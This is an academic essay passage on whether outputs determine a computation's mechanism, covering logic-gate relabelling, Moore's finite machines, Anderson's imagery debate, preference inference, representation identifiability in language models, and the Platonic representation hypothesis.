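In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electronic device with two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) if both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950. To describe the device as computing a logical function, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

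| Input voltages | Output voltage | High means 1: AND | Low means 1: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If low means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Chalmers's conditions don't settle which gate it is, because the device would behave as both truth tables require for every possible input.

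The same thing can happen with addition. Take a chip that adds two binary numbers of seven digits each and gives an answer of eight digits. If high means 1, one pattern of voltages represents 36 and 59 as inputs and 95 as the output. If low means 1, the same pattern represents 91 and 68 as inputs and 160 as the output, which is one more than their sum. This holds for every pair of inputs. With one choice of labels the chip adds, and with the other it adds and then adds 1. (Unlike plus and quus, these two descriptions differ for every sum.)

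Some logical functions stay the same when we exchange 0 and 1. For example, a device that turns high into low and low into high computes "not" whether high stands for 0 or 1. But such functions become rare as the number of inputs grows, falling from a quarter of all logical functions with two inputs to one in 65,536 of those with five. So Fresco and colleagues reject the idea that only small, uninteresting systems have this ambiguity.

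Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish changing the labels from changing which physical states we group together. They describe a device that works with three ranges of voltage:

- If exactly one input is between 7 and 10 volts, so is the output.
- If both inputs are between 0 and 3 volts, so is the output.
- In every other case, the output is between 4 and 6 volts.

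The device computes "exactly one of the two" if we count only 7 volts and above as 1, and "at least one of the two" if we count everything from 4 volts up as 1. Exchanging 0 and 1 does not turn either function into the other.

For this device, we could avoid the choice by keeping all three ranges, since the full table contains the information in both simpler tables. This is harder for a brain, because many of its signals vary continuously. If we kept every difference between them, we would be describing the physical mechanism (grade 4) rather than a more abstract organisation that a computer could share.

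### What could settle the choice

According to the semantic view of computation, what a system computes depends on what its states represent. Shagrir defends a version of this view in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). He accepts that one system can implement several abstract structures, but holds that it typically computes only one function, which the content of its states helps to determine. If the high voltage represents "true", the device is an AND gate. This view gives a definite answer wherever the states have definite content. But it is awkward for functionalists who hoped to explain content by computation, because they would need content to determine which computation is taking place. And if externalists are right that content depends partly on things outside the brain, examining the brain alone could not reveal what it computes.

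The view also makes computation only as objective as content is. The philosopher Frances Egan regards the ordinary content of computational states as a gloss that theorists add to help explain what a system does. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir argues that such content helps determine which mathematical function a system computes. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan acknowledges his conclusion that the computational description would then be partly a gloss too.

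Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, argues instead that what a part of a system computes depends on its function, meaning how it contributes to the system's goals, and on how it interacts with its immediate surroundings. A locust neuron shows how this can guide research. The neuron helps the insect escape from approaching objects by combining signals about their size and speed. It appears to add the signals where they meet, but if they represent the logarithms of size and speed, adding them amounts to multiplying size by speed, just as a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found that earlier parts of the neuron compress the signals roughly as logarithms do and that a later part approximately reverses the compression, and they concluded that the neuron multiplies.

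As Fresco and colleagues acknowledge, the question may arise again for the neighbouring parts. If it is also unclear what they compute, we can say what the meeting place computes only given a certain description of its neighbours. The wider mechanism is still a good guide to grouping. If everything connected to the three-range device reacts the same way to 5 volts and 8 volts, we have a reason to group them together. The mechanism is less help in choosing the labels, because we can swap 0 and 1 throughout the system without changing how any part affects the others.

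The remaining option is to accept the ambiguity, as Chalmers did when he said that a system performs several computations at once. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf agree that the ambiguity isn't a defect, and speculate that brains exploit it by using one group of neurons for different tasks. But they think a scientist who stopped at "it computes either AND or OR" would give up too early, since the search for a better answer led to discoveries about the locust. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also give good reasons to prefer one computational description.

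### What a learner would have to share

The triviality arguments don't show that a brain has every causal organisation. Once we specify a level of detail, and with it a way of grouping physical states, there is a fact about which states lead to which others, including in circumstances that never occur. This fixes the causal organisation except for the names of the states, which we can change without changing how the states affect one another. Whether a high voltage switches on the next part doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, even if Searle is right that nothing in physics makes that voltage a 1.

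A functionalist can therefore treat the choice between AND and OR like the choice between two descriptions of the grain of salt. Exchanging the names of 0 and 1 leaves every state's role unchanged. For a learner trained on text, the outputs also limit the relabelling. Putnam accepted that we can't interpret a system's inputs and outputs however we like. The learner receives the numerals 36 and 59 and produces the numeral 95, just as the woman does. If we hold those numerals fixed, it doesn't matter which inner state we call 1.

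To have the woman's organisation, a learner would need a component for each of hers at the chosen level of detail, and these would have to affect one another as hers do. If researchers switched on its state for a carried 1 during another sum, the next digit should go up by one. The woman's neighbour, who rounds up, would fail this test at any level that includes the carried 1, even though his answers match hers. Researchers who compare neural networks often allow more than a change of names, and count two sets of representations as equivalent if they differ only by a linear transformation.

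Grade 3 also requires the same representations, so whether passing the test is enough depends on what gives inner states their content. On the semantic view, a learner with the woman's causal structure might still not be adding if nothing in it stands for numbers. On Lewis's view, having a state that plays nearly the whole role of carrying a 1 would be enough.

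## Whether outputs settle the mechanism that produced them

Once we fix a level of detail, there is a fact about how the woman with the pencil is organised, but an observer who sees only what she reads and writes may be unable to discover it, just as the face of the sealed clock did not reveal its works. Mathematicians have worked out, for several kinds of mechanism, how much can be inferred about the mechanism from its outputs.

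### Moore's sealed machines

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published the first general results in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His machines have a finite number of states. The current state determines the machine's output and, together with the next input, determines the next state. An experimenter may feed in any inputs and read the outputs but may not open the machine. Moore compared this experimenter to a psychiatrist, who works mainly with what the patient hears and says, rather than to a brain surgeon.

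Two machines read 0s and 1s one at a time and report, after each, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The first has two states, and the second has four because it counts the 1s up to 3 and then returns to 0.

| Machine | State | Report | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | E | even | stay in E | go to O |
| First | O | odd | stay in O | go to E |
| Second | 0 | even | stay in 0 | go to 1 |
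| Second | 1 | odd | stay in 1 | go to 2 |
| Second | 2 | even | stay in 2 | go to 3 |
| Second | 3 | odd | stay in 3 | go to 0 |

If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the first machine goes from E through O, O, E and O, and the second goes from 0 through 1, 1, 2 and 3. Both output odd, odd, even, odd. They will agree on every other input sequence too, because states 0 and 2 give the same output now and after any further inputs, as do states 1 and 3. If we merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, the second machine becomes the first.

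Moore proved that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, exactly one machine with the same input-output behaviour has the fewest states, apart from how we name them. Two histories of inputs are equivalent if the machine will respond in the same way to any inputs that follow. A machine that gets all the outputs right must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent, so it needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories. The smallest machine has exactly one state for each class. The real machine might also be in different states after equivalent histories, but its outputs could not show this, because they would be the same either way.

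Complete data therefore reveal something about the machine's internal states. Any machine that reports odd and even correctly has states that fall into two groups, which work as E and O do. But no single part of the machine has to correspond to either group. Suppose engineers build the four-state machine from two switches and store the counts 0 to 3 as off-off, off-on, on-on and on-off. The count is even when both switches are in the same position, so neither switch alone represents "even".

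How much we can learn from the data also depends on what we record as inputs and outputs. Suppose we show the woman one column of digits at a time, starting with the units, and she writes each digit of the answer before she sees the next column. Unlike the output of Moore's machines, what she writes depends on the current column as well as on her state. Machines of this kind, which include the vending machine, also have a unique smallest equivalent. Hers has two states, "nothing carried" and "1 carried", so we can conclude from her outputs that she somehow keeps track of the carry. If we instead show her whole sums and record only finished answers, the smallest machine of this kind has a single state and a long list of answers. That machine fits her neighbour, who rounds up and subtracts, equally well.

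Moore also showed that no finite experiment is enough by itself to identify a machine. However long we test a machine, some other machine would have given the same results so far but will behave differently later, such as one that swaps "odd" and "even" after a million inputs. A finite experiment can identify the smallest equivalent machine if the experimenter knows the greatest number of states the machine could have and its transitions don't involve chance. When transitions do involve chance, as a person's slips seem to, two different machines with equally few states can produce exactly the same statistics.

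### Anderson on pictures and descriptions in the mind

Psychologists studying mental imagery met the same problem in the 1970s. They disagreed about whether a person who imagines a letter has in mind something like a picture or an abstract description made of propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never settle the question, because psychologists can only test a representation together with the processes that use it.

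He divided a theory into an encoding E, which turns a stimulus into an inner representation, a transformation T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding D, which turns a representation into a response. Suppose a rival theory uses different representations, and a function f translates each representation of the first theory into one of the rival's. The translation must be one-to-one and computable in both directions. The rival can then use these processes, where the operation on the right comes first:

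E* = f · E

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

D* = D · f⁻¹

When we run them in order, each f cancels the f⁻¹ that follows it:

D* · T* · E* = D · f⁻¹ · f · T · f⁻¹ · f · E = D · T · E

The rival passes through a corresponding state at every step and gives the same response.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw tilted letters and judged whether each was normal or a mirror image. The further a letter was tilted, the longer they took. An imagery theorist can explain this with a grid of filled and empty squares that the mind turns a little at a time until the letter is upright. Anderson proposed instead a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles to an axis, in which the mind changes the recorded angle a little at a time. If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in either theory. Anderson thought that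 changing a number slowly, when it could be replaced at once, was no more arbitrary than turning a grid slowly.

Response times count against a mimic if we know how fast its basic operations can be. In the general construction, the mimic has to translate back, carry out the original step and translate forward again in the time that the original theory allows for the step alone. Anderson accepted this but replied that the mimic's operations might be faster, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule that out. He added that a simpler mimic usually exists, as it does for the letters. Still, each independent limit on speed or memory excludes some mimics. If the woman slows down whenever there is a carry, someone could claim that she really rounds up and pauses for no reason on exactly those sums, but hardly anybody would believe it.

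Anderson himself had some hope for arguments from efficiency. Cooper had reported that people compare a complicated shape with a remembered one as fast as they compare a simple shape, but take longer to compare verbal material when there is more of it. Explaining this with a single abstract code requires assuming that the mind can also process words in parallel but doesn't, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He also doubted the finding, because the complicated shapes had been altered at more points, so people could have spotted the changes while remembering a smaller share of each shape. He concluded that evidence about efficiency might show whether the mind uses one code or two, but not what either code is like.

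He allowed that physiological data could in principle be decisive but thought the data of his day were not. For example, damage to the right side of the brain tends to impair performance on spatial tasks, but this would also happen if all knowledge were propositional and the procedures for spatial tasks were located on the right. Researchers can now record far more from the brain than they could in 1978.

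Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. He alleged that Anderson had, among other fallacies, assumed that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The assumption fails if, for example, a mental picture contains details that the description leaves out. But behaviour would not settle the mechanism even without this assumption. The two machines that report odd and even behave alike, although one has two states and the other has four, so no one-to-one translation connects them.

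The assumption matters more to what a learner would have missed. If two sets of representations translate into each other and the operations on them correspond step by step, some people feel that the difference between them is almost meaningless, and Anderson agreed. He was in effect treating pictures and descriptions like the two accounts of the grain of salt. This seems right for whole states, but their parts can still differ. Damage to one corner of a grid would remove whatever was in that corner, while damage to a list might remove one line of the letter, wherever that line was. We could therefore use breakdowns to distinguish two systems that behave alike when intact.

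### One policy and many goals

To explain what people do, we usually distinguish what they want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behaviour is not enough to separate the two without further assumptions. Their observer knows a person's whole policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation, and so has already reached grade 2. A reward function R represents what she wants by assigning each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner p represents her reasoning, including its biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

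Suppose the woman adds correctly when she is rested but forgets to carry when she is tired, so that she writes 95 for 36 + 59 in the morning and 85 late at night. The natural account is that she wants correct answers and that tiredness disturbs her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supplies three other pairs that fit just as well:

1. (p_π, 0): She wants nothing, since every action has a reward of 0. Her planner produces the policy π whatever the reward function is.
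2. (p_g, R_π): She wants to do exactly what she does. R_π is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other, and the greedy planner p_g chooses the action with the highest reward. On this account the 85 is not a mistake.
3. (−p_g, −R_π): She wants to avoid exactly what she does. Her actual action has a reward of −1 and every other action has 0, but her planner always chooses the lowest.

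More observation can't exclude any of these pairs, because each yields the entire policy. Preferring simpler pairs doesn't exclude them either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines of code can construct each of the three pairs from π, so all three are close to the minimum. Simplicity also doesn't exclude a fourth pair, which reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward in the natural account. The woman then wants incorrect answers but pursues the opposite of what she wants, which takes hardly any longer to describe.

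Armstrong and Mindermann argued, without proving it, that the natural account is more complex than the three degenerate pairs. The natural account has to specify which actions are errors and how large the errors are, which π does not contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to separate the bias from the preference in every offer. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the natural account has the shortest program.

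The proof compares the lengths of programs but doesn't show how the shortest ones work. The shortest program for the woman's policy might compute the correct sum and then work out how tiredness changes it. We could turn this program into the first pair just by adding a line that declares her reward to be 0, and the part that computes correct sums would still be there. Someone who examined the program could find something like her goal in it, whatever reward it declared. Whether short programs for human behaviour contain such parts is an empirical question.

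People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is one example. We need such an assumption even to use the woman's own testimony. If she looks at the 85 and exclaims that she forgot to carry, all the pairs predict that behaviour too.

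A learner that only has to predict the woman's behavior can ignore this problem. But the problem is serious for Sutskever's suggestion that a model could work out how a wiser person would behave, because the model would have to keep a person's goals while improving her planning. On the natural account, better planning would lead the woman to write 95 at night as well. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she would go on writing 85 at night, and if she wants to avoid what she does, she would stop writing 95 in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that, when nothing is known about a person's reward function, anything an assistant does on her behalf has at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

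### What equal predictions do settle

Outputs reveal more if we know the general form of the mechanism, and the last step of a language model has a simple form. The model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, f(x), called its final representation. It also has a list g(y) for each token y. To score a token, it multiplies the corresponding entries of the two lists and adds up the products, which we can write as f(x)·g(y). It then converts the scores into probabilities:

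p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′

Two models can have different lists and make the same predictions. If one of them doubles every entry of f and halves every entry of g, for example, no score changes. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, the final representations of models with equal predictions can differ only by a linear change of this general sort. To see why, choose a reference token y₀ and compare the logarithms of two probabilities, which removes the sum:

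log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models. Suppose the lists have d entries. The diversity condition requires that there are d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent in each model, so that none of them is a combination of the others. We then have d equations for the d entries of f(x), which is enough to determine them. If f′ is the second model's representation, it follows that

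f′(x) = A f(x)

with one invertible matrix A that works for every text.

The theorem assumes that the two models have lists of the same length and make exactly the same predictions. Models with random starting values and ordinary training almost never violate the diversity condition. In 2024 Emanuele Marconato and colleagues extended the analysis to models that violate this condition or have lists of different lengths. They showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns occur either in all models with the same predictions or in none. In one such pattern, the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman".

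These results compare models only with each other, and only at the last step. A model that looks up a stored sum and a model that works through the columns could arrive at the same f(x). Nobody has shown that a person has such a final list of numbers, so the theorem gives us reason to expect that successful learners resemble each other, but not that they resemble her.

To connect a model with the source of its text, one has to assume something about the source. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts c, such as a topic or a tone, generate both the text so far and the next token:

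p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summing over all combinations of concepts c

They prove that a language model's final representation is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concepts, given the text, and A and b are the same for all texts. The proof requires the following:

- Each concept has a limited number of separate values, and the concepts account for every connection between the text so far and the next token.
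- The model's predictions match the true probabilities, which takes enough data, enough capacity and successful training.
- The diversity condition holds for some set of tokens, which we can call anchors.
- The text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- Any one anchor, taken by itself, suggests nearly the same concepts as any other.
- Continuing a text with one anchor instead of another hardly changes how probable the concepts are.

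The last two conditions are the hardest to accept, because "goalkeeper" suggests different topics from "parliament". They apply only to the anchors, but the model needs one more anchor than its lists have entries, so a large model needs thousands.

Under these assumptions the model recovers what an ideal reader could infer about the concepts from the text. Someone who has read many of the woman's sums could infer that she tends to forget carries. A model that represents this will assign 85 a higher probability, and it will have learnt a fact about her procedure without following it. The model may also lose some of what the reader could infer. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and A compresses over a million logarithms into a few thousand entries, so different states of knowledge can get the same representation. The theorem also cannot show that people's minds contain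 such concepts, because it assumes that concepts generated the text, and Churchland could reject that assumption.

In practice, two models never make exactly the same predictions. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their final representations are not even approximately linear transformations of each other. This is possible because the divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, while the representations depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the difference adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence, but the natural logarithms differ by 13.8. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally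 well. They defined a stricter measure of distance that guarantees similar representations when it is small, and in experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to one another by that measure.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) examines what a perfect next-token predictor has to contain. Hong calls a list of numbers T predictive sufficient if the probabilities of the next token depend on the past only through T. Like the states of Moore's smallest machine, T can ignore any difference in the past that does not affect the prediction. But T only has to account for the next token, whereas Moore's states account for everything that might follow. Two detective stories might have named different murderers and both be about to continue with "the", and the same T would then do for both.

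If a T with k entries exists and none of its entries is redundant, k numbers are enough for the best possible prediction. Any invertible linear transformation of T works equally well if the step that reads out the probabilities changes to match. If we also assume that the average next value of T is a linear function of its present value, ordinary least-squares regression recovers that function, again up to an invertible linear transformation. Hong does not claim that trained models satisfy these assumptions.

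A perfect predictor may also contain more than T. Hong adds a quantity that drifts at random and that the model ignores when it predicts. The predictions remain optimal, so no test of them could reveal the drift. Some recent systems, however, run their inner state forward for several steps without producing a token, and the error in the hidden quantity then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Optimal prediction therefore guarantees that the model summarizes the past well enough to predict, but not that its inner states develop as the true ones do, let alone that they go through the writer's own steps.

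### Whether anyone could do the learning

Outputs can be enough to determine a mechanism even if nobody could find it in practice. For example, a long enough coded message usually has only one key that turns it into sensible text, but with a good cipher no computer could search through all the keys. "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (Iris van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could supply them.

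They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of those appropriate in s. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate, the program must succeed more than 5% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, but not too quickly.

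The proof reduces a problem already known to be hard to Ingenia's. In the known problem, someone supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. If Ingenia had a fast method, she could proceed as follows:

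1. She treats the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and applies her method to them.
2. She tests the resulting program on new examples.
3. If the program beats chance, a good program exists. If it repeatedly fails to, none does.

In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara showed that the known problem is at least as hard as any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP. If they are right, no fast method solves Ingenia's problem either.

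Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything a short program can do, which computer scientists already accepted. Human behaviour is much more regular than an arbitrary distribution; a chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. To show the error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The proof works as before, yet neural networks have learnt to label those photographs. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

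Inductive bias explains how learning can succeed in such cases. No learner does well on every possible problem, but the design of convolutional networks, which learned to label ImageNet, happens to suit natural images. Guerzhoy argues that a valid proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the possibility that some inductive bias suits that behaviour. He does not claim that learning human-like cognition is feasible, and nobody has proved that it is.

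Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, which suggests that human text is much easier to learn from than the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get larger, and they regard existing systems as decoys at best. Even a sound proof of this kind would only concern matching what people do, so its failure removes an obstacle to grade 2 but doesn't show that a learner could reach grade 3.

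One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pencil and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, so some of what they write must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret list of random numbers is uninteresting, because nobody could predict them if the list is missing from the data. People who carry out long procedures usually write down intermediate results, and learning may become easier if the data include them. A learner given the carried 1s above the woman's columns has less to work out than one given only her answers.

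## Whether a good predictor of people must work as people do

Outputs leave many mechanisms open, but a learner has to end up with one of them, and something about the task of prediction might lead it to the one people use. In 2023 Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this. He was answering the view that Patel had put to Sutskever, that a text predictor can't surpass people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.)

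Someone who picks the primes 89 and 97 can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" just by multiplying them. A model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. That is harder, and nobody knows a practical way to do it when the primes have several hundred digits. Predicting mistakes can also be harder than making them. A woman who writes 85 for 36 + 59 has only forgotten to carry, but a good predictor has to estimate how likely she is to forget. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress, who can work out which errors her character would make without being prone to them herself. He concluded that the models' task is different from being human, and harder, so it would be surprising if they came to think as people do.

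Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI safety, agreed that human ability sets no limit on a text predictor, but he rejected Yudkowsky's reasoning about how it would think. He argued that people are predictors too, because part of what a brain does is reduce its errors in predicting sensory input, a task that also has no upper limit of difficulty. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison. We also can't infer much about what a system does from how hard its task is to do perfectly. For example, people who try to predict lottery numbers don't develop extraordinary minds by trying.

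Kulveit thought the answer depends on how a system uses its limited resources. He divided human errors roughly into systematic and random. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to imitate the process that causes it. If the woman always drops the carry when she is tired, a model could predict 85 by adding column by column and leaving out the carry. If she slips at random, it would do better to give 85 a small probability and use its capacity for something else. So limited resources can push a model towards human ways of thinking or away from them.

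Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that human ability isn't enough to do the models' task well. That is true, but it doesn't support his conclusion about how the models think. A later reviewer of his post observed that this conclusion depends on whether the two tasks are different, and that it matters little which is harder. A harder task could require everything that people do and more. Kulveit's answer is better, but it doesn't tell us what effect the limits have in a given case.

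### Hard tasks and the number of solutions

One argument for convergence rests on the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They compare a network that tells two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with one that sorts photographs of real objects into 1,000 categories. Many kinds of network could do the first task, including one that only measures how dark a certain corner is. Far fewer can do the second, which requires recognising a chair from any angle and in any light. If brains can do it too, a successful network is more likely to resemble a brain.

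Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. They say this makes the principle a tautology, since adding a requirement can't add solutions. But the solutions that remain aren't necessarily alike. They treat the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They expect two systems to be similar to the extent that both perform the same tasks with the same resources.

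Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned a version of this idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's list into the other's. They are strongly aligned if the units themselves match one to one, apart from scale. Weak alignment is a looser requirement, because a linear map can mix all the units together, but it can imply strong alignment. Many networks apply a step in which each unit gives zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in proportion to it, so the graph of the unit's output has a bend. A linear map can't remove a bend, so if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their bends must be in the same places, and therefore their units must match.

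Yamins and Nayebi then showed that alignment at the last layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones, an effect they call zippering. This requires both networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer duplicates the work of others. The result can also fail for exceptional parameter settings, which would have zero probability if training chose evenly from all possible parameters, but real training doesn't. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still need to test both assumptions, for brains as well as for artificial networks.

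Experiments on small networks show why the difficulty of the task matters. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied networks that had learnt to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some represented the two numbers as angles and added the angles. Others averaged two positions on a circle and worked out the answer from the midpoint. Modest changes to a network's design could switch it from one method to the other. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, so whether the networks work alike depends on the level of description. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which, as the task got harder, different networks became more alike in their activity but less alike in their connection strengths. The lobster circuits also had similar activity but different parts.

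By this standard, adding two-digit numbers is easy. A table of 10,000 answers covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and the woman and her neighbour do the addition differently. Predicting all human text is extremely hard, which is a good reason to expect successful language models to resemble one another, but a weaker reason to expect them to resemble people, who have a different task and different resources. Rothschild (2026) notes in *The New Associationism* that AI systems train on vastly more data than any human encounters and use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart.

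### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to it, networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different tasks and some learn from pictures and others from text, provided that their data come from the same world. If the hypothesis is right, it would matter much less that people and language models learn from different things.

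Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. More capable language models scored higher against vision models, but the scores were low in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one pair of models and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

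Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million pictures and captions, the score fell to 0.008, still far above chance. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be whatever other vehicles there are. In a large one, the vision model may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so they no longer agree. Pairs of vision models did not lose agreement this way. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size, agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

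*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also questions the rising trend, because larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Their layers produce longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity that some measures give to unrelated data. They also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score, since researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues took 204 pairs of models, shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how high the scores still went. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of overall geometry. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They proposed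 that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates relations from distances, but finds that relations converge across the whole collection too. Its evidence includes the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also questioned Gröger and colleagues' correction, which turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85 in one family of language models. They traced such reversals to picking the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear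 whether models converge in their overall geometry.

Likeness between models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (CKA 0.864) than after it (0.612), and attributes the remaining likeness to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. Training doesn't change the length of the lists, so their length can't explain the drop. These figures compare language models only with one another, so training may still bring a language model closer to something else, such as a vision model.

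None of these measures can establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without some account of what gives representations their content, anyone defending the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking chance correlation for genuine representation. Even perfect agreement wouldn't solve this problem, as the matching libraries of Earth and Twin Earth showed. The tests also compare finished representations, so they can't show whether two systems reach them by the same steps.

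### The states of an ideal predictor

Some researchers have asked more directly what perfect prediction requires. Imagine a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. Someone starts watching at an unknown point. If she sees 1 and then 1, the second must be the toss, so a 0 must come next. If she sees 1 and then 0, the 0 may be the toss, in which case another 0 follows, or the 1 may have been the toss, in which case a 1 follows. These possibilities are equally likely, so she should give each a probability of one half. A belief state is an assignment of probabilities, like this one, to the states the machine might be in.

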